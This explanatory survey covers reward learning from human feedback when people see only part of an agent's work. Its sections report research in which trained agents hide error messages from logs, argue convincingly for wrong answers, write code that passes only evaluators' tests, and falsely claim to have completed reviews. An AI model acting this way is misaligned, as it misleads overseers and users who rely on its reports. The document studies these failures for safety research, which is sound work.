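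The 97% should also be treated with caution. In the paper's main experiments, which also gave the reward model all the relevant features, the feeding robot succeeded in only 60% of runs after 52,326 comparisons and in 6% after 780. Tien and colleagues do not explain the difference. In nearly all the training runs for the main experiments, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller *signed* difference between spoon and mouth, so it scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the mouth. Yet this model picked the better run in 97.6% of the test pairs. A reward model can therefore go wrong even when it has all the relevant features, and high accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that it has learned the right reward.

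When the food was hidden, the error could at least be measured on the training data. The learned reward was 0.68 from the true reward, compared with 0.17 when the food was visible, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions are equivalent. A designer can't make this measurement outside a simulator, because there is no true reward to compare against.

Tien and colleagues also tried some general remedies for wrongly learned rewards. Penalizing the policy for straying from the training data made it perform worse. The policy still performed poorly after fifty rounds of new comparisons, with each round drawn from the latest version of the policy. Giving the reward model a more informative input worked better. In a task where the robot scratches an itch, performance rose sharply once the input included an explicit signal that a scratch had succeeded. This remedy requires the designer to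 know what information is missing and to have a sensor for it.

### When the hidden part is the person's own state

There may be no sensor for the missing variable if it is in the person's head. For example, a reader who loses confidence in a text after an early mistake may reject a later paragraph that she would have accepted on its own. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding an internal state u to an MDP. The agent sees the state of the world s but never u, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for an action a is r(s, u, a), and the agent receives only feedback that depends on this reward, such as a thumbs-up that becomes more likely as the reward rises.

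Kausik and colleagues prove that replacing the actual internal state u with its probability distribution given the visible history doesn't change any policy's expected return. A reward function defined over visible histories is therefore enough, and the agent doesn't have to reconstruct u.

A reward function defined over single states is not enough, and neither is a policy that looks only at the present state. In one counterexample, the world has two states and moves to either with equal probability at each step, whatever the agent does. It starts in state 1. The person is satisfied if the agent takes action 2 until state 2 first appears and action 1 from then on. An agent that remembers the history can always satisfy her, but an agent that knows only the present state and the step number cannot. If the world is in state 1 at the third step, the agent should take action 2 if the second step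 was also in state 1, and action 1 if it was in state 2. Each case has a probability of one quarter, and no single action is right in both, so the agent without memory fails at least a quarter of the time.

The simplest fix is to treat each history as a separate state, but with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are about 10¹⁷ histories. The algorithms that Kausik and colleagues propose avoid part of this difficulty by learning separately how the visible states follow one another, which does not depend on the person's internal state. Learning the reward is still difficult if the designer considers many possible rules for how her reactions depend on the past. The algorithms' guarantees also assume that one of the rules considered is correct and that the visible history fully determines her internal state.

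The timing of feedback can matter even more. Kausik and colleagues use the example of a combination lock that clicks only if every digit so far is right. With six digits, ten options for each and a reliable click after every correct digit, 60 tries are enough. If feedback comes only at the end, it can take a million. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth with feedback only at the end, but that a known algorithm, GOLF, can avoid it with feedback at every step. A person who comments on each step of a proof gives feedback much as the clicking lock does. However, these results assume idealized feedback, and the paper has no experiments with people.

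### Raters who differ in ways nobody records

RLHF usually pools comparisons from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects raters' judgements but that the reward model does not receive. The food on the spoon is hidden context, and so is a rater's own taste if the data does not record who made each judgement.

Suppose 70% of users gain 2 units when the assistant deletes old drafts instead of archiving them, and 30% lose 10. On average, deletion makes users worse off by 1.6 units. If users choose between the two options with β = 1, the first group picks deletion 88% of the time and the second almost never, so deletion wins about 62% of the comparisons. A reward model with one score per option fits that figure by scoring deletion 0.48 higher than archiving. It gets the sign wrong because comparisons record which option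 people prefer but barely distinguish a large loss from a very large one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* addresses hidden context by estimating a distribution of utilities for each option instead of one number. A wide distribution can alert the designer to hidden context. Estimating a distribution also allows risk-sensitive choices, such as avoiding an option that some people may find very harmful. The paper links hidden context to jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to produce what its training was supposed to prevent.

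The paper leaves open when the method recovers the distribution accurately, and the example shows why this is difficult. A 62% share is equally consistent with the divided population and with a population of identical users who each slightly prefer deletion. Anonymous single answers to this one question would not separate the two cases, but repeated answers from the same people would, since nearly a third of users in the divided population would hardly ever choose deletion.

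### Scoring beliefs instead of observations

Sometimes the agent can infer a hidden feature from what it observed earlier. For example, suppose a feeding robot can't see the food but can detect jolts. Arriving at the mouth with food on the spoon is worth 1, and with an empty spoon −1. The robot's belief that the food is still there is 0.9 after a smooth approach and 0.2 after a jolt, although its sensors read the same on arrival in both cases.

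A reward model defined over single observations has to give both arrivals the same score, so a policy trained on it has no reason to avoid jolts. A reward model defined over beliefs scores the average reward over the possible hidden states:

r(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a)

This gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 after the smooth approach and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 after the jolt. A model defined over whole histories could also distinguish these cases, but it would have to learn from labelled comparisons which of the many possible histories matter. The belief condenses each history into one probability per hidden state, but to compute it the agent needs a model of how the hidden state changes and how it affects the sensor readings. If nothing the robot observes is related to the food, its belief about the food adds no information and the belief-based reward has no advantage.

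In practice the agent has to learn that model from data, and it will contain errors. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse how these errors affect the learned reward. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the transition and observation probabilities from unlabelled runs. The algorithm alternates between inferring the hidden states under its current estimate and adjusting the estimate to fit them.
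2. Go through every run in the comparison data and compute the belief at each step by Bayes' rule.
3. Average the reward features over each belief, add them up along each run, and take the difference between the two runs in each pair.
4. Find the reward weights that make the person's recorded choices most probable under the Boltzmann formula.

The designer still has to specify the hidden states and the reward features. A robot whose model has no state for "food has fallen off" cannot form a belief about whether that has happened.

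An error in the estimated model distorts the belief afresh at every step, so the distortions might pile up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded if a number α is below 1. On average, the distance between the computed belief and the correct one after t steps is at most

c · (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α)

where c is proportional to the error in the model. In their four-state example, α is 0.88, so the total never exceeds about eight times c. α is small when the world soon forgets its past, meaning that different hidden states tend to lead to the same next states. This excludes some ordinary cases. If a broken link stays broken and an intact one stays intact, the two states never lead to the same place, α is at least 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The same goes for any hidden fact that never changes. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic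 worlds, so a belief may still be accurate where the theorem is silent.

### The price in data

The error in the learned reward weights then has a bound of roughly

C₁ / √N + C₂ · √ε

where N is the number of comparisons, ε is the average error in the beliefs, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the problem. More comparisons shrink only the first term. If the second term is 0.1 and the designer wants a total error of at most 0.3, the bound calls for 2.25 times as many comparisons as with perfect beliefs. If the second term is 0.2, it calls for nine times as many, and at 0.3 no number of comparisons is enough to guarantee the target. At that point the designer should spend the effort on a better model of the world. The error measure gives little weight to features that hardly vary across the comparisons, so a small bound says little about those.

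The method also uses a lot of unlabelled data. In a synthetic test with 25 hidden states, Zolnouri and Cayci used 105,000 runs of 200 steps for each estimate. After 20 rounds, the typical error in the model fell to 42% of its starting value. They had selected test models that met their conditions, and the theorem requires a starting estimate close to the truth. In a separate test of the reward-learning step, they distorted the beliefs by set amounts and fitted the weights to between 10 and 50,000 simulated comparisons. The error fell as the number of comparisons increased and was generally larger when the beliefs were more distorted, as the bound predicts.

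The theorem's least realistic assumption is that the person compares two runs by their belief-based scores, as if she had seen only what the agent saw and had drawn the correct conclusions from it. Someone who saw less than the agent would not judge that way, and neither would a carer who watches the food fall. Suppose that, given the robot's observations, run A is equally likely to be 4 units better than run B or 2 units worse. The average advantage is 1, so the assumed formula predicts that she picks A 73% of the time. A carer who can see the food picks A 98% of the time when it is better and 12% when it is worse, or 55% overall. From these choices, the robot would infer an advantage of 0.2 instead of 1. The same error arose with the divided users, and here too a rare but very bad hidden outcome could reverse the sign of the inferred advantage.

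## What does the agent learn from a person who sees only part of its work?

A carer can see food fall off the spoon when the feeding robot can't detect it. With software agents, the person usually sees less than the agent does. The folder assistant's user, for example, sees only a file listing and a closing message. If she compares two clean-ups and prefers the one with the shorter listing, the training program uses her choice as evidence about the clean-ups, although she judged only the listings.

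### Learning how good the work looks

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from such choices. In their model, the agent sees the full state of the world and the person does not. Let h be everything that happens in a run and G(h) its return. The person sees only a sequence of observations o, such as the lines of a log, and forms a belief B(h | o) about which run produced it. These probabilities make up the *belief matrix* B, which has a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each possible run. After seeing o, she estimates the return as

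(B·G)(o) = Σₕ B(h | o) G(h)

The person's belief can be any probability distribution, whether or not she reached it by Bayes' rule. When she compares two runs, she chooses between them by the Boltzmann formula, using her estimates of their returns instead of the actual returns.

The training program assumes that she saw everything. On that assumption, the logarithm of the odds that she picks h over h′, divided by β, equals the difference in return between the two runs. With unlimited comparisons the program knows those odds exactly. But they came from her estimates, so the program actually recovers the difference (B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′). If it takes one run as a fixed reference and compares all the others with it, it ends up with the following function, give or take a constant:

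G_obs(h) = (B·G)(O(h))

Here O(h) is what she sees of run h. The *observed return* depends only on O(h), so it gives the same score to any two runs that look the same to her. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy with the highest average observed return, J_obs, when it should find the one with the highest average true return, J. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

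The derivation requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given run always looks the same to the person. If a run could look different on different occasions, her choice frequencies would be averages over several probabilities, and taking the logarithm would no longer give a difference between two estimates. The reward model must also be able to give any score to any run.

Having the person choose by a different rule would not always help. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent passes over the best action whatever rule she uses. The best action and a mediocre one lead to outcomes that look identical, except that the best action occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. If the learned reward is higher for the shared appearance, the agent takes the mediocre action, which produces that appearance every time. If the reward is higher for the other appearance,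 the agent takes an action that leads directly to the third outcome.

### Overestimates and underestimates

A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which its observed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its *underestimation error* is the shortfall in the opposite case:

E⁺(h) = max(0, G_obs(h) − G(h))

E⁻(h) = max(0, G(h) − G_obs(h))

A policy's two errors are the averages of these over the runs it produces. Lang and colleagues use them to define two faults of a policy relative to a reference policy. In their main result, the reference policy is the truly optimal one.

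A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and average observed return are both higher than those of the reference policy. Such a policy makes the person overrate its work, and training rewards it for that. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. The agent corrects the person's unduly low opinion of its work in a way that makes the work worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The advisor is better informed, but the hour would have been more useful if the student had stopped after fifteen minutes.

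Their theorem applies when observations are deterministic, the learned policy maximizes the observed return but not the true one, and the reference policy maximizes the true return but not the observed one. The learned policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that, for every run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the observed return minus the true return, so the same holds for a policy's averages. The learned policy has a higher observed return and a lower true return than the truly optimal policy, so its observed return minus its true return is larger. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher or its underestimation error lower. Higher overestimation error combined with the higher observed return is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation error combined with the lower true return is overjustification.

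The theorem therefore classifies the failures but doesn't predict how often they occur or how much they harm the person. A learned policy can be suboptimal even when the person underestimates its results. Suppose an excellent result worth 10 looks exactly like a disaster worth −50, and the person thinks the two equally likely, so she values anything that looks that way at −20. The agent will instead choose a result worth 5 that she believes is worth 4, and she never gets the result worth 10.

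### An error message that disappears

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software while the person reads a log. In the first example, the agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The installation succeeds with probability p. If the agent runs it normally, the log records success or failure. The agent can instead add a short instruction that discards error messages. A success then still appears in the log, but after a failure the log looks as if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

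The drivers are worth 1 to the person, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. A hidden failure subtracts a further r, because she dislikes concealment. When the log shows only the drivers, she assigns probability q to a hidden failure and 1 − q to the agent never having tried to install CUDA.

| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Observed return |
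|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | success | 11 | 11 |
| Failed, error logged | error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed, error hidden | nothing | −4 − r | 1 − q(5 + r) |
| Agent stopped | nothing | 1 | 1 − q(5 + r) |

The only difference between installing normally and hiding errors is what the log shows after a failure. Training therefore favours hiding if an empty log scores higher than a logged error, that is, if 1 − q(5 + r) is greater than −4. This holds whenever

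q < 5 / (5 + r)

At r = 1, the threshold is about 0.83, so the agent benefits from concealment unless the person is more than about 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. At r = 5, a suspicion of just over 50% is enough to remove that benefit, because she considers a hidden failure much worse than a visible one.

With r = 1 and an even chance of success, installing normally has an average true return of 3.5, hiding errors 3.0, and stopping after the drivers 1. If the person thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or a stop after the drivers, the observed return of hiding errors is 4.5, while that of installing normally stays at 3.5. The agent therefore learns to hide errors, and she overestimates its work by 1.5 on average, which is deceptive inflation. If she instead assigns a probability of 0.9 to a hidden failure, the observed return of hiding errors falls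 to 3.3 and the agent learns to install normally, which is what she wants.

More suspicion can also hurt her. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. With q still at 0.9, stopping has an observed return of −4.4, because she reads the empty log as a probable cover-up. Trying the installation normally has an observed return of −2.5. So the agent learns to attempt an installation that usually fails, because she can tell from a visible error that it hid nothing. This is overjustification, and it lowers her true return from 1 to −2.5.

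If her suspicion is below the threshold, the agent hides errors in this case too. The agent never learns to stop, whatever the value of q, because trying with errors hidden always looks better than stopping. A failed attempt leaves the same empty log as stopping, and a successful one leaves a very welcome success message.

### When silence is good news

In the second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the installer prints only errors, so NumPy may be installed if nothing is printed. The agent can also request detailed output, which confirms a successful installation but adds text to the log that the person would rather not see. If nothing about NumPy appears in the log, the person believes with probability t that the agent installed it and with probability 1 − t that it never tried.

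Lang and colleagues' formulas correspond to payoffs, on top of whatever Python is worth, of 5 for a quiet success, 5 − r for a success with detailed output, −1 for a failure and 0 for stopping. With an even chance of success and r = 1, the averages are as follows:

| What the agent does after Python | True return | Observed return if t = 0.9 | Observed return if t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
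| Installs it with detailed output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A trusting person gives the agent credit for an installation that it never attempted, so the agent learns to stop. A distrustful person gives it too little credit for a quiet success, so it learns to produce the long log. The agent's behavior switches at t = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5, which is 0.3 here. The agent never learns the quiet installation that the person wants, whatever her level of trust, because stopping produces the same silence without the risk of an error message.

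Stopping at t = 0.9 shows both faults at once. The person overestimates the work by 4.5. With the quiet installation, she would have underestimated it by 0.25 on average. Stopping removes that underestimate but also leaves NumPy uninstalled.

Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds in simulation. They fitted a reward model to the exact choice probabilities of a simulated person, then computed the best policy for that reward. They repeated this for many values of r and of the person's belief, keeping the chance of success at 50%. In the CUDA example, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing normally exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the simulations matched the formula except in four cases, where the agent used detailed output instead of stopping as predicted.

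The four exceptions probably arose because the simulated reward model gave each state a single score. Such scores can reproduce the observed return exactly in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy example, where the fitted reward was only an approximation. The simulations confirm the model's arithmetic, but they involved no people, so they don't show how real users read an empty log.

### If the person knew the agent's policy

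However, Lang and colleagues also prove that the average observed return of every policy equals its true return if the person knows the agent's policy exactly, knows how the world and the log work, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She may still misjudge individual runs, but her errors average to zero.

Suppose that in the CUDA example with r = 1 and even odds, the agent stops after installing the drivers half the time and otherwise tries to install CUDA with errors hidden. Three quarters of its logs then contain nothing about CUDA, and a third of those come from failed installs. A person who knows this sets q to one third and values such a log at −1. She overestimates each hidden failure by 4 and underestimates each honest stop by 2, but stops are twice as common, so the errors cancel and her average estimate equals the true average of 2.

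A person who knows that much hardly needs the log, because she could work out the policy's expected return without watching it run. Real raters know much less. A typical rater sees individual outputs but doesn't know how often the program that produced them takes shortcuts.

Training also changes the policy after the person has given her judgements. Suppose that when she compares runs, hidden failures account for 10% of the empty logs, and she knows it. An empty log then scores 0.4, while a logged error scores −4. The agent learns to hide every failure, until every empty log conceals one and is worth −5, but the reward model still scores it at 0.4. New comparisons would correct the score if she had noticed the change. But once the agent had gone back to reporting errors, she would be right to trust empty logs again, and the next round of training would again reward concealment.

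Even if a training program accounts for the person's limited view, it may be unable to recover her objective, because her choices may not contain enough information about it.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Most early experiments on language models that mislead people produced the behaviour on purpose, for instance by instructing a model to deceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training would produce it unintentionally. They used two small models of that period, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs to solve problems it was given.

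Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model on two rewards. One reward model was fitted to people's evaluations of answers and arguments, and the other to the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of two models. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly tested programs with two or three simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

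35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after |
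|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than guessing at random between the two answers. The last column compares only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise.

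The evaluators made at least as much effort on the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

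The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. The program it wrote after training passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

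Wen and colleagues limited the evaluators' time but showed them the whole passage or program. Lang and colleagues' model can still describe this case if o stands for what a person takes in before time runs out. The programming reward comes closest to a limited view, because what a program does on the other tests doesn't affect its score. The experiment doesn't test the theorem itself, because Wen and colleagues neither measured the evaluators' beliefs nor looked for optimal policies. It also covers only two tasks and yes-or-no judgements, and the programming result is based on ten people.

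### Agents that write their own reports

The log in the installation examples can omit a failure but cannot contain a false success message. Lang and colleagues do not consider agents that tell the person directly how their own work turned out. By 2026, coding agents routinely ended long tasks with a summary of their results, which might be all the user read.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared such summaries with the record of what the agents had done. The researchers gave twelve models five kinds of review, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The files in each review fitted within every model's input limit, and the researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped the work. They counted a file as read if the agent or one of its helper programs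 had received even one line that appeared nowhere else.

By that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, left the gap unmentioned in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Claude Opus 5 claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs but never merely left a gap unmentioned. Grok 4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 66% of its incomplete runs and rarely made a false claim.

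Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, so they could also measure what users would have missed. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

The installation model may help explain why training might favour a false claim. Suppose a complete review is worth 10 to the person. A partial review is worth 4 if the agent admits that it is partial, and −2 if the agent presents it as complete, because she then relies on it. If she believes a claim of completeness with probability b, the claim has an observed return of 12b − 2, which exceeds the 4 for an honest admission when b is greater than one half. In Smyth and colleagues' data, agents made 409 false claims and completed 366 reviews, so at most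 47% of their claims to a full review can have been true. A person who knew this would score the claim slightly below the admission, but someone with ordinary trust in software would score it above.

It is less certain that training produced the behaviour. Smyth and colleagues mention both Lang's and Wen's work as a possible explanation, but they tested finished models and did not compare them before and after training. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, in which case training would never have separated doing the work from claiming to have done it.

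According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three later OpenAI models in the benchmark still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. There is no comparable figure for the same models without this training, so the 93.6% doesn't show that the training had no effect.

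The rates may not carry over to everyday use. Smyth and colleagues designed the five scenarios to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also used another language model to classify the reports. Requiring agents to delegate to helper programs increased the number of files read, but across the six models tested this way, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

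Checking whether an agent did what it reported also misses cases where the agent took the actions but overstated what they established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes such cases.

In one case from that 2026 paper, an agent ran a start-up test with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it. The paper recommends that the agent report what the test established and list the remaining checks separately. The person could then see whether the plugin was known to work or had only been tested, as long as the agent reports truthfully.

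## Can the true objective be recovered when the person's beliefs are partial or wrong?

In the installation examples, training rewarded concealment because the program treated the person's choices as judgements of what had really happened. A program that had an accurate model of her beliefs could correct for this. But it can't directly observe her beliefs or her objective, and every choice she makes depends on both.

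*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, and her call could have either of two explanations. She may want the money and think, judging by the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens.

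Let w be 1 if she wants the money and −1 if she wants Bob to have it, and let q be the probability she gives to having the better hand. If calling would win or lose her the same amount compared with folding, she does best to call whenever

w · (2q − 1) > 0

Her call shows that the two factors have the same sign, but not whether that sign is positive or negative. If she could see Bob's cards, q would be 0 or 1 and her choice would reveal w, as long as she plays rationally for what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's general result concerns what an agent can learn without assuming such rationality.

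### Any objective can explain any behaviour

They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and the *planner* p, which includes all her biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy. They assume that the agent already knows her full policy π, so it can learn nothing more by watching her. A pair explains her behaviour if p(R) = π.

For every reward function R, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any objective. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the agent then follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

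Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, but they assumed that the person acts optimally. Under that assumption, watching her in enough different environments would narrow down the candidates, but this doesn't help if her way of planning is also unknown.

A planner that ignores the reward function is an absurd model of a person, so one might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be:

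- Every reward is zero, and the planner always produces π.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

For any pair that explains π, applying the planner to the reward function gives π. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest pair that explains π.

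A similar argument applies to the correct pair. The behaviour stays the same if the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner is changed to pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, and these changes add very little code. An agent therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether someone is pursuing an objective or pursuing the opposite objective and systematically failing. If the agent gave equal weight to these two explanations and none to any other, every action would have an expected reward of zero and the agent would have no reason to act.

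Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A realistic planner has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers change what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so a "reasonable" explanation contains information that the behaviour does not. The conjecture is plausible, and the result about reversed signs holds without it.

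Some people have suggested other measures of simplicity, such as counting running time as well as length, but a planner that always produces π takes no longer to run than π itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity fails because a reward of zero is as simple as possible. Limiting only the planner's complexity fails because "take the highest immediate reward" is a very simple rule. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that others would pass. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since the correct pair could have the shortest description in a contrived one.

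A more serious objection is that people work out what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone could not have supplied these. On this view, value learning is still possible, but the designer has to supply such assumptions.

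### Assuming how the person decides

The most common approach is to assume a form for the person's choice rule. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, applied to the long-run value of each action, but leave her level of rationality, β, unknown. Their method places a prior over reward functions and β, then updates both from her behaviour. In their experiments, it inferred preferences accurately from demonstrators who acted suboptimally, and the resulting policies satisfied those preferences better than the demonstrators' own behaviour did.

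Their prior allows only positive values of β. This rules out a person who tends to choose the worst option, which removes the problem of reversed signs. They also assume that the demonstrator sees the state of the world.

When a person's beliefs are partial or wrong, the agent can still learn from her actions, provided that it knows what she saw. Suppose half the drafts in a folder are superseded and half are still in use. The person sees only a label, which is right nine times in ten. She deletes a draft labelled "superseded" that the agent knows to be in use. An agent that assumes she knew the draft was in use will conclude that she would rather lose such a draft than keep it.

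An agent that takes the label into account will infer that she was 90% sure the draft was superseded. If deleting a superseded draft gains her g and deleting one in use loses her l, deletion was the better choice if 0.9g > 0.1l, so the agent learns only that l is less than 9g. In a longer task, the agent would apply Bayes' rule to everything she saw to reconstruct her belief at each step, then look for reward functions under which her actions make sense given those beliefs. Her belief replaces the state used in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

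The reconstruction depends on her reasoning the way the agent assumes she does. If she thinks the labels are always right, the agent can infer from her deletion that g is positive but can infer nothing about l, so the bound of 9g is unfounded.

People also make systematic mistakes, which the Boltzmann formula treats as random. Suppose the agent thinks tidying the folder is worth either 1 more or 1 less to the person than postponing it. With β = 1, each postponement multiplies the odds in favour of "less" by e, or about 2.7, so ten postponements turn even odds into about 22,000 to 1.

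But she may be a procrastinator. Suppose the effort of tidying has a value of −6 to her, the benefit has a value of 10 and arrives a week later, and she divides the value of anything d weeks away by 1 + d (hyperbolic discounting). Four weeks ahead, tidying is worth −6/5 + 10/6, or about 0.5, so she puts it in her calendar. When the day comes, it is worth −6 + 10/2 = −1, so she postpones it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, including *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, that uses Bayesian inference to identify such biases and the person's preferences together. An agent that considers hyperbolic discounting can explain both the calendar entry and the postponements with a single objective. But the agent can't determine from her behaviour whether the plan or the later reluctance expresses what she really wants, so the designer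 needs another normative assumption.

### What feedback leaves open when the beliefs are known

Lang and colleagues consider a training program that is given β, which describes exactly how the person chooses, and the belief matrix B, which describes exactly what she believes after each observation. With unlimited comparisons, the program could calculate B·G, her estimate of the return for each observation, up to a constant. They ask whether this is enough to determine G, the true return of each run.

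Whether the true objective can be recovered depends on two sets of return functions. The first is the *kernel* of B, written ker B, which contains every function G′ for which B·G′ = 0. If the person averages such a function over the runs she considers possible, she gets zero whatever she has observed. The second is the *image* of Γ, written im Γ, where Γ is the matrix that turns rewards for single states into the return of each run. It contains every return function that some assignment of rewards to single states can produce.

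According to the theorem, a return function G̃ leads to exactly the same choice probabilities as G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

for some constant c and some G′ that belongs to both ker B and im Γ. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets the *ambiguity*. The constant is harmless because it raises the value of every policy equally. The term G′ can change which policy is best, and no number of comparisons will reveal it.

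The proof relies on the fact that comparisons determine her estimates up to a constant. Two return functions therefore give the same choice probabilities only if B·G and B·G̃ differ by a constant. Once that constant is removed, the difference between the functions must lie in ker B, and also in im Γ because both functions come from rewards on states.

The folder gives a one-step example with three outcomes. The person can't tell the first two apart and considers them equally likely.

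| Outcome | What she sees | True return | Another return that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts archived, links intact | short listing | 4 | −1 |
| Drafts archived, links broken | short listing | −2 | 3 |
| Drafts left in place | long listing | 0 | 0 |

She values a short listing at (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and a long one at 0, so with β = 1 she picks the short one 73% of the time. Raising the first outcome's return by any amount x and lowering the second's by x leaves the average at 1, so her choices stay the same. These changes, (x, −x, 0), make up ker B. With only one step, each outcome can have any reward, so im Γ excludes nothing and the ambiguity is all of ker B. The last column of the table shows x = −5, and a program that settles on those values will prefer to break the links.

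Now suppose that a warning appears on her screen in 20% of the cases where links are broken, and never when they are intact. If she knows this, a short listing without a warning leaves her 5/9 sure that the links are intact. She values that listing at 5/9 × 4 − 4/9 × 2, or about 1.33, and a listing with a warning at −2. The program can now infer the return of broken links from her choices about listings with warnings, and then use the 1.33 to work out that intact links are worth 4. The change (x, −x, 0) would now alter her reaction to the warning, so it is ruled out and the ambiguity is gone.

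This calculation assumes the program has a record of whether she saw a warning. If it has only the outcome and the probability that each outcome produces a warning, its data on her choices are averaged over what she might have seen. Lang and colleagues show that the program can undo this averaging if the table of observation probabilities is invertible in a suitable sense, as it is here.

### When other runs fill the gap

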